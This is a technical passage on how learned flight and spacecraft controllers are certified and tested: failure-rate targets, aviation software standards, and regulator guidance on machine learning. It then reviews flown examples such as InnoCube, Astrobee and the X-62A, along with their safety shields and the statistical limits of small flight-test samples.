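The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. Historically, serious accidents occurred about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally:

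10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The target is less strict for some smaller aircraft. FAA guidance for the simplest class of small piston aeroplanes allows a catastrophic failure condition up to once in a million flight hours. For large aeroplanes, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If one faulty sensor can crash the aircraft by giving bad data to both the controller and the shield, showing that the sensor rarely fails does not satisfy this rule.

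Engineers can show that hardware meets a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour without observing such a rare event. For example, if service records show that each of an actuator's two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation is reasonable for parts that fail at random, although engineers must still look for causes that could make both channels fail.

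Regulators require a software development process whose strictness increases with the severity of the possible failure. They do not ask for a measured failure rate, because software does not wear out and identical copies share every mistake. The standard reference for this process is DO-178C, which replaced an earlier version in January 2012, according to the software-testing company LDRA. At level A, the strictest level, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it, and people other than the developers check much of the work.

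Nobody can convert such a process into a probability of failure. Its defenders argue that software developed this way has a good safety record and that there is no credible way to measure a probability close to 10⁻⁹. The first problem for a learned controller is traceability. Engineers can trace the requirement "stay 45 degrees from the Sun" to a line of code in the shield, but not to particular parameters of the network.

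### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper remains the main argument against measuring such rates. Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 2.3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Katz and colleagues estimate that the world's jet transports together fly more than 75 million hours a year. If all of them used the same new controller, reaching that total would take about 31 years, and any change to the controller would restart the count.

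Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not avoid the problem, because experiments cannot establish at these rates that two separately written programs fail independently. If they did, the pair could reach 10⁻¹⁰ in the same way as the actuator's two channels, and testers could verify each program's rate in a few hundred thousand hours. Without assuming independence, testers would have to run both programs together for the same 2.3 billion hours to rule out a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The argument applies equally to a learned controller and its shield.

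Accelerated simulation answers part of this argument. A thousand processor cores, each running a simulator 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 2.3 billion flight hours in 96 days. They would need a little over two hours for the small piston aeroplane's target of 10⁻⁶. Simulation can also test independence, using the count of shared failures described earlier.

The remaining part concerns real flight. Every real failure is either one that the simulator would reproduce or one that it would not, so:

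P(failure in flight) ≤ P(failure in the simulator) + P(failure that the simulator misses)

More simulation reduces the uncertainty in the first term. Without other knowledge of the vehicle, only real tests can bound the second, and 1,000 flight hours without a surprise support a limit no lower than 0.23 per cent per hour. The sum is then about 0.23 per cent per hour, whether the simulated failure rate is one in a million or one in a billion. Knowledge of physics and experience with similar aircraft can justify a much lower figure, but that is engineering judgement, not a statistical result. Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore still holds for the aircraft, even though fast computers have made it practical to simulate the required number of hours.

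### Military airworthiness and flight-test safety

Military authorities approve their own aircraft and assign each hazard a risk level based on its severity and probability. In the United States, the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but high risks go to the service's top acquisition official.

The US system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, treats software separately. Engineers classify it by how much control it has over a hazard, and a controller falls into a less demanding category if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. Catastrophic hazards, however, require the strictest development and testing with or without that mechanism. Adding one therefore reduces the evidence required for moderately severe hazards more than for the worst ones.

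AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence acquisition, cites a Navy instruction that requires a flight readiness review before the first flight of any new air vehicle. The instruction also requires one before the first flight with a major change to hardware, software, flight envelope or objectives, unless an earlier review covered that change. A team that plans to retrain its network between flights should agree beforehand on which changes count as major.

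Flight-test organisations also review the safety of each test. They can approve a controller for testing that would never qualify for routine service, because they control the conditions. The crew can start at high altitude, keep other aircraft away and stop if a measurement passes an agreed limit. Stress testing is especially useful for these reviews because the failures it finds can help reviewers decide which manoeuvres to postpone and which measurements to watch.

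### Rules for learned components

Regulators have begun to adapt these processes to machine learning, but their published work fits some learned systems better than others. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward. It proposes gaining experience with low-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so an applicant cannot demonstrate compliance with it.

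EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes "learning assurance", which extends the usual development process to training data and training. Applicants have to define the range of conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent it. They also have to provide evidence that the trained model is stable across that range and robust in adverse conditions, with attention to unusual combinations of conditions at the edges of the range. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

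The robustness requirement is the one closest to stress testing. A worst-case search can provide evidence of how the controller behaves in adverse conditions, and the coverage measures described earlier can show how much of the operating range the tests reached. EASA mostly lets applicants choose their method. It does not treat a search that finds no failures as proof, and a low simulated failure rate does not replace the rest of the process.

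The bigger difficulty for flight controllers is the type of learning the guidance covers. EASA's concept paper and its 2025 proposal deal with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, similarly limited the planned first issue of their joint machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to supervised models trained before use.

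There is a technical reason for leaving out reinforcement learning. Engineers can test a runway detector on held-out images because its answers do not change which image comes next. A controller has to be tested in closed loop, so much of the evidence comes from a simulator instead of a data set. An applicant with a controller trained by reinforcement learning would have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence is acceptable.

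The shield may offer an easier route to approval. ASTM International, another standards organisation, publishes F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of a complex function with a monitor and a trusted backup. Engineers can develop the monitor and backup by conventional methods, then argue that the aircraft is safe whatever the complex function does. That argument depends mostly on the shield, so it is important to test the shield with an adversary in place of the controller.

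### How ACAS X gained acceptance

ACAS X, the airliner collision avoidance system, is the best precedent for a flight system whose decisions come from optimisation instead of handwritten rules. Its developers combined Monte Carlo simulation, importance sampling and adaptive stress testing, and researchers also applied formal methods to it.

The main safety figure for such systems is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that ACAS X's predecessor, TCAS, reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and their pilots follow its instructions. The corresponding risk ratios are about 0.13 and 0.016.

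A ratio is easier to defend than an absolute rate. If the traffic model makes dangerous encounters twice as common as they really are, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio can still be wrong if the model misrepresents how encounters unfold, for example by using the wrong distribution of climb rates. A team replacing a conventional controller with a learned one could make a similar comparison by flying both through the same disturbances. This would show whether the new controller improves on an accepted one, but not whether it meets a target such as 10⁻⁹.

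Besides measuring safety, developers counted unnecessary alerts and instructions that reversed an earlier one. Balancing these goals took 15 months of alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it.

The team then flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight test campaigns and used the data to update and validate its simulators. The tests also revealed performance issues that the simulations had not settled, and pilots gave feedback on the alerts. Even if the encounters had been drawn at random and none had failed, they would support only the claim that the failure rate was below 0.8 per cent. The flight tests were valuable because they made the simulated results more credible.

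The system then flew across the United States in unscripted conditions for a nine-month evaluation, which led to changes in its traffic-alert logic and further adjustments to the software that tracks other aircraft. The comparable trial of TCAS had led to a higher altitude threshold below which it withholds certain alerts. Both systems had been analyzed extensively before these trials, which suggests that a learned controller with a good simulation record will also need changes once it flies in real conditions.

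Acceptance also depended on institutions outside the development team. Katz and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. The designers regularly presented safety and alerting results to committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and aircraft operators, and other groups often evaluated such systems independently.
2. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published the required performance, the tests and the decision logic itself.
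3. The FAA issued instructions for manufacturers building the equipment, under the designation TSO-C219.
4. Each manufacturer must show that its equipment works safely on a particular type of aircraft before installation.
5. Pilots and controllers receive training and procedures, including a rule that pilots follow the system when it conflicts with air traffic control.

Monitoring continues after a system enters service. Each time ACAS X instructs a pilot to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a record of the instruction, and regulators and researchers collect these records to look for problems. For a learned controller, logging every shield intervention would serve the same purpose.

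The ACAS X precedent supports making simulation central to a safety case, but most learned controllers will lack several of its advantages. ACAS X gives instructions to pilots, who still fly the aircraft. Its developers had months of radar data on real traffic and a widely used predecessor for comparison. Its decisions come from a published table that every manufacturer implements in the same way, whereas each retraining of a learned controller produces a new set of decisions. Researchers have compressed such tables into neural networks, and Katz and colleagues expect certifying systems with machine-learned parts to require new regulatory processes.

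### Stress testing and formal review compared

The table compares a well-run stress-test campaign with the reviews and rules above.

| | Stress-test campaign | Reviews and rules | Which is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Finds unexpected combinations of the disturbances it includes | Starts from possible harm and can include what the simulator omits | Reviews for breadth, the campaign for unexpected combinations |
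| Traceability to requirements | Links failure margins to requirements, but not to parts of the network | Link each requirement to code and tests, which works for the shield | Reviews for the shield; neither for the network's parameters |
| Model credibility | Can compare simulators, but shares their common errors | NASA grades eleven factors but sets no minimum | Reviews |
| Independence | Depends on who chooses the tests and holds the random seeds | Bring in people outside the project | Reviews |
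| Failure probability | Estimates or bounds it within the simulator | NASA's readiness review sets no number; civil targets do not apply to software errors | The campaign |
| Hardware tests | Usually few, because they run in real time | Expect evidence from the real equipment and its operating environment | Reviews |
| Authority to accept risk | None | Responsible officials accept it, sometimes with the consent of those at risk | Reviews |

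## How learned controllers that have flown were tested

Only a few learned controllers have steered a real spacecraft or a full-size aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* sorts 203 papers by their main form of testing. Three report flights in orbit, and two of those describe the same flight. Another 11 used test beds, hardware or flight software on the ground, and nearly all the rest relied on simulation. The count does not include the flight with the fullest published test record, in which Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues flew their network on a small satellite.

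### From textbook equations to orbit

Each stage of the satellite's testing replaced part of the simulation with real equipment.

| Stage | Real | Simulated | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook simulation | Nothing | Everything, with simple equations | Thousands |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing | Everything, with a model of this satellite | Number not stated |
| Processor in the loop | Spacecraft processor | Control board, wheels and motion | 10 |
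| Hardware in the loop | Processor, control board and reaction wheels | The satellite's motion and surroundings | 8 |
| Orbit | Everything | Nothing | One reported in detail |

In a processor-in-the-loop test, the network runs on the satellite's processor, which is connected to a simulator on another computer. The simulator sends the processor a message in the satellite's data format, the network returns an attitude waypoint, and the simulator calculates how the satellite would move. This cycle repeats, so the test checks both the network's behaviour and its running time.

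A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the equipment that carries out the commands. The processor sent each waypoint to a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels, the spinning masses that turn a satellite. The board reported to the simulator, which updated the satellite's motion. The team did not measure the force the wheels produced, so these tests could have missed a wheel that pushed less than its speed readings implied.

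The processor tests exposed the two problems mentioned earlier, an error in calculating the waypoints and commands that came too often for the satellite to settle. The team had found neither in the simplified simulator, where it ran its adaptive stress tests and combinatorial tests. Ten processor tests were enough to expose both, probably because each affected most flights.

For future missions, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend stress testing in the simple simulator, followed by a few processor tests to check timing and interfaces, and hardware tests of the final design or high-risk scenarios. They skipped tests with robots that imitate the satellite's motion, mainly because the network did not process camera images or other raw sensor data.

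AFRL announced what appears to be the same flight in July 2026. Operators uploaded the network to the satellite, and it controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit without human intervention. The risk was low because the network controlled only where the satellite pointed, not because of the shield, which ran only in shadow mode. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or radio contact, which Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues consider manageable compared with the risks of controlling its path.

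After the flight, they reran the ground tests in simulation from the satellite's actual starting conditions and compared the results with the flight. They explain that nobody can know those conditions precisely enough days ahead, so tests before a flight can give only trends and expected bounds. The rerun is a fair check of the simulator, but an easier one than predicting the flight.

The simulated and real attitudes mostly agreed to within 5 degrees, and differed most as the satellite settled after big turns. A tester can compare failure margins with this figure. For example, a simulated flight that clears the 45-degree Sun limit by only 3 degrees could still violate it in orbit.

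The flight also stayed within conditions like those simulated. The statistical model that predicted the network's performance scored how much conditions differed from the simulated flights used to build it, and this score stayed low. The close agreement is therefore little evidence of the simulator's accuracy in conditions it had not covered.

### LeLaR on the InnoCube satellite

An earlier project to fly a learned attitude controller on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite tested software interfaces and preset wheel commands in orbit, but the learned controller never took control. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that did control a satellite's attitude in orbit, on the 4.2-kilogram InnoCube, launched in January 2025. Once a second, the network set the torque of the satellite's three reaction wheels, which gave it more direct control than a network that only chooses waypoints.

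Djebko and colleagues prepared the controller for errors in the simulator by varying the simulator during training. They changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis. To model sensor noise, they measured it on a test copy of the satellite in a cooled vacuum chamber and increased it by 20 per cent. In the final round of training, they also varied the starting rotation rates and allowed an error of up to 25 per cent in the correction for the satellite's own magnetism. These variations were all part of training, and the team reports neither an independent worst-case search nor a failure probability.

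The shield, called the Safety Cage, was based on an analysis of how the satellite could fail and how serious each failure would be. The main danger was spinning faster than 20 degrees per second, which could strain the antennas, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. The shield limited the wheels' speed and torque and monitored the satellite's rotation separately.

Limiting wheel speed limits how fast even a faulty controller can spin the satellite. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, then

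satellite's rotation rate = wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite inertia

Based on the published values, a wheel at its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute can turn the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around either of its short axes. The satellite turns more easily around its long axis, so a wheel limited to 700 revolutions per minute can still turn it at about 24 degrees per second. The separate check on rotation rate was therefore necessary.

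If a measurement passed a limit, the shield would switch off the network and stop sending commands. Doing nothing is a safe backup for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and collects enough power even while tumbling. An aircraft has no equivalent safe backup. Operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

The first test took place on 30 October 2025. The team had tightened the safety limits after training the network, but it still reached its target in 114 seconds. They then retrained it with the new limits and used that version for the later tests.

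The reaction wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not include. After being switched on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Measured speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute, and wheels turning slowly could stop responding. In one manoeuvre, a wheel failed to respond for several seconds twice in a row, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. The team left the simulator unchanged to see whether the controller could handle this behaviour without further training.

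The satellite's learned controller worked in orbit, but more slowly than in simulation. The table shows how long the satellite took to come within 1 degree of its target on every axis and stay there for at least 15 seconds.

| | Simulation: average (range) | Orbit: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven repeated manoeuvres | 34 s (14–38 s) | 66 s (44–96 s) |
| Six varied manoeuvres | 50 s (26–96 s) | 87 s (52–124 s) |

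With a difference this large, a shield that uses a deadline, such as the one described earlier for a spacecraft recovering from actuator faults, could interrupt manoeuvres that would succeed. In the repeated manoeuvres, the slowest simulated run took 38 seconds and the fastest real one took 44. A 38-second deadline would therefore have interrupted all seven real manoeuvres, all of which succeeded.

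The 1-degree accuracy is also relative. InnoCube has no star tracker, and in these tests it estimated its attitude by adding up gyro readings from an assumed starting point. Any drift in the gyros would have turned the satellite without appearing in the reported error. This estimate was acceptable for comparing controllers but would not be enough to verify a limit such as a minimum angle from the Sun.

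The network met the 1-degree criterion in 13 of 13 manoeuvres, and the satellite's conventional controller met it in five of 13. Djebko and colleagues present this comparison only as context, because the original mission never needed accuracy better than 17 degrees and nobody had tuned the conventional controller for more. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights don't show whether it would have worked.

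### Astrobee on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, a neural network from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced Astrobee's usual controller for about seven minutes and commanded the robot's forces and torques.

In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) tested the network in simulation on 10,000 randomly varied goals with each of ten random seeds. It came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the goal in 92 per cent of runs. When they varied the robot's mass by up to its full normal value, success fell to 89 per cent. A version trained on larger mass variations reached 95 per cent at normal mass, but the team had no time to test it on the station.

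In the 8 per cent of cases counted as failures, the controller missed a target position or orientation. The simulation could not measure the probability of a collision because it contained no walls or other objects.

The team next ran the network in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on a real robot at Ames Research Center. The robot floated on air bearings above a granite table 2 metres square, so it could slide in two directions and turn about one axis. It drifted sideways and rotated more than intended, as it had in simulation, but finished within the permitted error. It also completed its manoeuvres with a robotic arm attached as extra mass. The robot could not move on the table in the other three ways it moves in orbit, so the network first controlled all six together on real hardware aboard the station.

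The robot then performed eight manoeuvres in the experiment, called APIARY (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). It undocked, turned, moved forward and approached its dock, but the first docking attempt failed. When the robot's position error passed a set threshold, the software automatically returned control to the usual controller, which held the robot still. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded.

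This is the only flight described here with a published record of a backup taking over from the network. The team could not establish the cause of the failure but suspected an error in the robot's estimate of its position. The backup, the robot's usual controller, relies on the same estimate, so a worse error might have disabled it too.

The learned controller did worse than the usual one throughout the tests. When undocking on the station, it stopped short of its half-metre target but within tolerance. It had come closer to the target in simulation. One failure in eight manoeuvres is consistent with the simulated failure rate of 8 per cent, because at that rate about half of all eight-manoeuvre flights would include at least one failure. It is also consistent with a much higher rate. The simulated tests had not included docking.

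### The X-62A and the VENOM F-16s

In December 2022, several teams flew learned controllers on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to carry experimental control software. The teams had first trained and tested the controllers in simulation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the ACE programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The X-62A flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board to take over.

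The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement gives neither the size of the differences nor the number of simulated flights.

AFRL describes 12 test flights that month and credits the aircraft's safety trip system with making rapid changes possible. A trip system disconnects the experimental controller and returns the aircraft to its normal controls. Engineers could revise a controller using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. This is much easier to justify if the safety case depends on the trip system and the pilot, which stay the same, than if it depends on the controller's failure rate, which engineers would have to measure again after each revision.

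By 2023 the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could independently disengage the controller but never needed to during the dogfights.

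If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A pilot could hardly notice a wrong turn, decide to intervene and change course in that time. The gradual build-up and agreed minimum distances therefore matter as much as the switch, because they give the pilot time to use it.

The X-62A has also flown a safety filter based on control barrier functions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests in September 2024 in which human pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter succeeded at all 14 test points. These flights followed the earlier recommendation to test a shield alone against an adversary, but they do not show how the filter would work with a learned controller.

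The dogfights tested the controllers under easier conditions than combat would. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Flights in which a controller receives accurate positions over a data link do not test how it handles the sensor errors that would most concern a stress tester.

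In July, DARPA (2026) announced flights of ordinary F-16s fitted with a control kit under the VENOM programme. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with a switch. The kit operates the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changes to its core software. The announcement gives no results from tests before flight and no failure rate.

### Ways to disengage instead of a failure rate

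The table covers only what the published accounts report. The military programmes may have done more testing than they have described.

| | Controller's authority | Stress tests reported | Failure probability | Shield or override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Corporation satellite | Chose attitude waypoints | Adaptive and combinatorial, in the simple simulator | Not stated | Shield in shadow mode only | Kept clear of the Sun; close match with simulation |
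| InnoCube | Set wheel torques | Varied conditions in training; no worst-case search | Not stated | Safety Cage, idle as backup, 15-minute limit | All 13 manoeuvres met the criterion, more slowly than in simulation |
| Astrobee | Set forces and torques | Random goals and masses | About 8% missed the goal in simulation | Automatic return to the usual controller | One failed docking, then a successful one |
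| X-62A | Flew the aircraft, including dogfights | None described in detail | Not stated | Safety pilots and trip system | No disengagement needed in the dogfights |
| VENOM F-16s | Flew the aircraft | None described | Not stated | Pilot with a switch | Flights under way in July 2026 |

None of these accounts uses a measured failure rate to justify the flight. The risk to a vehicle is the product of three probabilities:

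P(damage) = P(dangerous error) · P(nothing stops it in time) · P(it then causes damage)

Stress testing mainly estimates the first probability, that the controller makes a dangerous error, while these programmes relied on keeping the other two low. InnoCube could tumble harmlessly, so the third probability, that an unstopped error does harm, was small for almost any error. An F-16 can easily be lost in a dogfight, so the X-62A team relied on keeping the second low by stopping errors in time. If a controller makes a dangerous error on one flight in 50, and the safety pilot stops 99 per cent of those errors in time, the aircraft is at risk on one flight in 5,000. A test organisation might accept that risk for a short series of flights, but it would be far too high for routine service.

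The published accounts do not measure the second probability either. Flights on which nobody had to disengage the controller provide no data on how often a pilot would succeed. A pilot's chances also depend on the type of error, since a slow drift gives more warning than a sudden turn towards another aircraft.

This approach becomes weaker as controllers become more independent. DARPA expects the VENOM flights to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft commanded by human pilots. Without a pilot on board, an automatic shield or a distant operator has to stop the controller's errors, and the controller's failure rate matters more. Longer missions have the same effect, because a satellite that can safely tumble for 15 minutes may not be able to stop working for a year.

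### Why a few successful flights say little about rare failures

The binomial formula from the section on random sampling gives the failure rates that these flights can rule out. The table treats each set of flights as independent trials of one fixed design, which overstates how much they can rule out.

| Flights or manoeuvres | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
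| Aerospace Corporation satellite, 1 flight | 0 | 90% |
| Astrobee, 8 manoeuvres | 1 | 41% |
| InnoCube, 13 manoeuvres | 0 | 16% |
| X-62A, 21 flights (loss of the aircraft) | 0 | 10% |

Twenty-one safe flights in a row are also nearly as likely with a poor controller as with an excellent one. A controller that crashes once in 100 flights would complete all 21 safely 81 per cent of the time, while one that crashes once in a million would almost always do so. The first controller crashes 10,000 times as often, yet the 21 successes are only about 1.2 times as likely with the second.

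The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The X-62A's software changed between flights, so no single version flew all 21 flights. Seven of InnoCube's manoeuvres repeated essentially the same turn within 15 minutes, with much the same temperature, wheels and sensor errors. Test teams also choose when to fly and begin with the easier manoeuvres, so test conditions are not a random sample of the conditions in service.

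A few flights are much more likely to reveal simulator errors that affect all or nearly all flights than errors that rarely matter. An effect present on one flight in five has an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten flights, but an effect present on one flight in 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance. InnoCube's wheel delays were common enough to appear within weeks. Once engineers have measured such an effect, they can add it to the simulator and search again for rare failures, some of which may occur only when a delayed wheel coincides with another disturbance.
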